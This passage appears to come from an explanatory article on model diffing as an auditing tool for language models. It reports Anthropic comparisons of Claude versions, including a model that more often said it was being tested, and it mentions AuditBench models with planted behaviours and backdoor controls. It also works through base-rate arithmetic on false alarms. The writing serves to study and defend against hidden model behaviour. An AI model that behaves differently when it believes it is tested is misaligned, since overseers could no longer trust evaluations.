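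Anthropic also amplified the logit difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The amplified model said more often that it was being tested. It was also blunter, probably because training had reduced sycophancy.

This is the most persuasive example of model diffing on a released model, but the researchers already had a good idea of what to look for, because the model's remarks about being tested had become more common during training. Someone without that idea would have had to pick out the relevant change from a list that also included features for word fragments, colons in data files and JavaScript syntax.

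Anthropic repeated the analysis for its 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no particularly concerning patterns. Many changes matched the purpose of the training. For example, features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became much more active across many tests, which Anthropic does not explain in the card. The researchers inspected only the features that had changed most, so the result is weak evidence that nothing concerning had changed.

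### Why most alarms may be false

Anthropic warns that a single comparison can produce thousands of candidate features, as happened with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. When few of the differences matter, even an accurate screen will produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that two models differ in 1,000 ways, of which 10 matter. A screen catches 90% of the differences that matter and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, and probably generous:

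true alarms = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5, or about 50

Only about 15% of the alarms are real, and the screen misses one important difference. If 100 of the 1,000 differences had been important, the same screen would have given 90 true alarms and 45 false ones, so two thirds of the alarms would have been real.

Researchers can't get the 5% figure from AuditBench, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. An audit can also count as successful even if it includes nine wrong guesses. To estimate the false-alarm rate, researchers would need to run the same tools on harmless fine-tunes, like those Petrowitsch and colleagues trained as controls for their backdoors.

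A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 8 true alarms and 2.5 false ones remain, so roughly three quarters are real. The second test should therefore work differently from the first. For example, an auditor could follow up a suspicious feature with a paired test of the two models' answers to new prompts. If both tests use the same LLM judge, many of the same false alarms could pass both.
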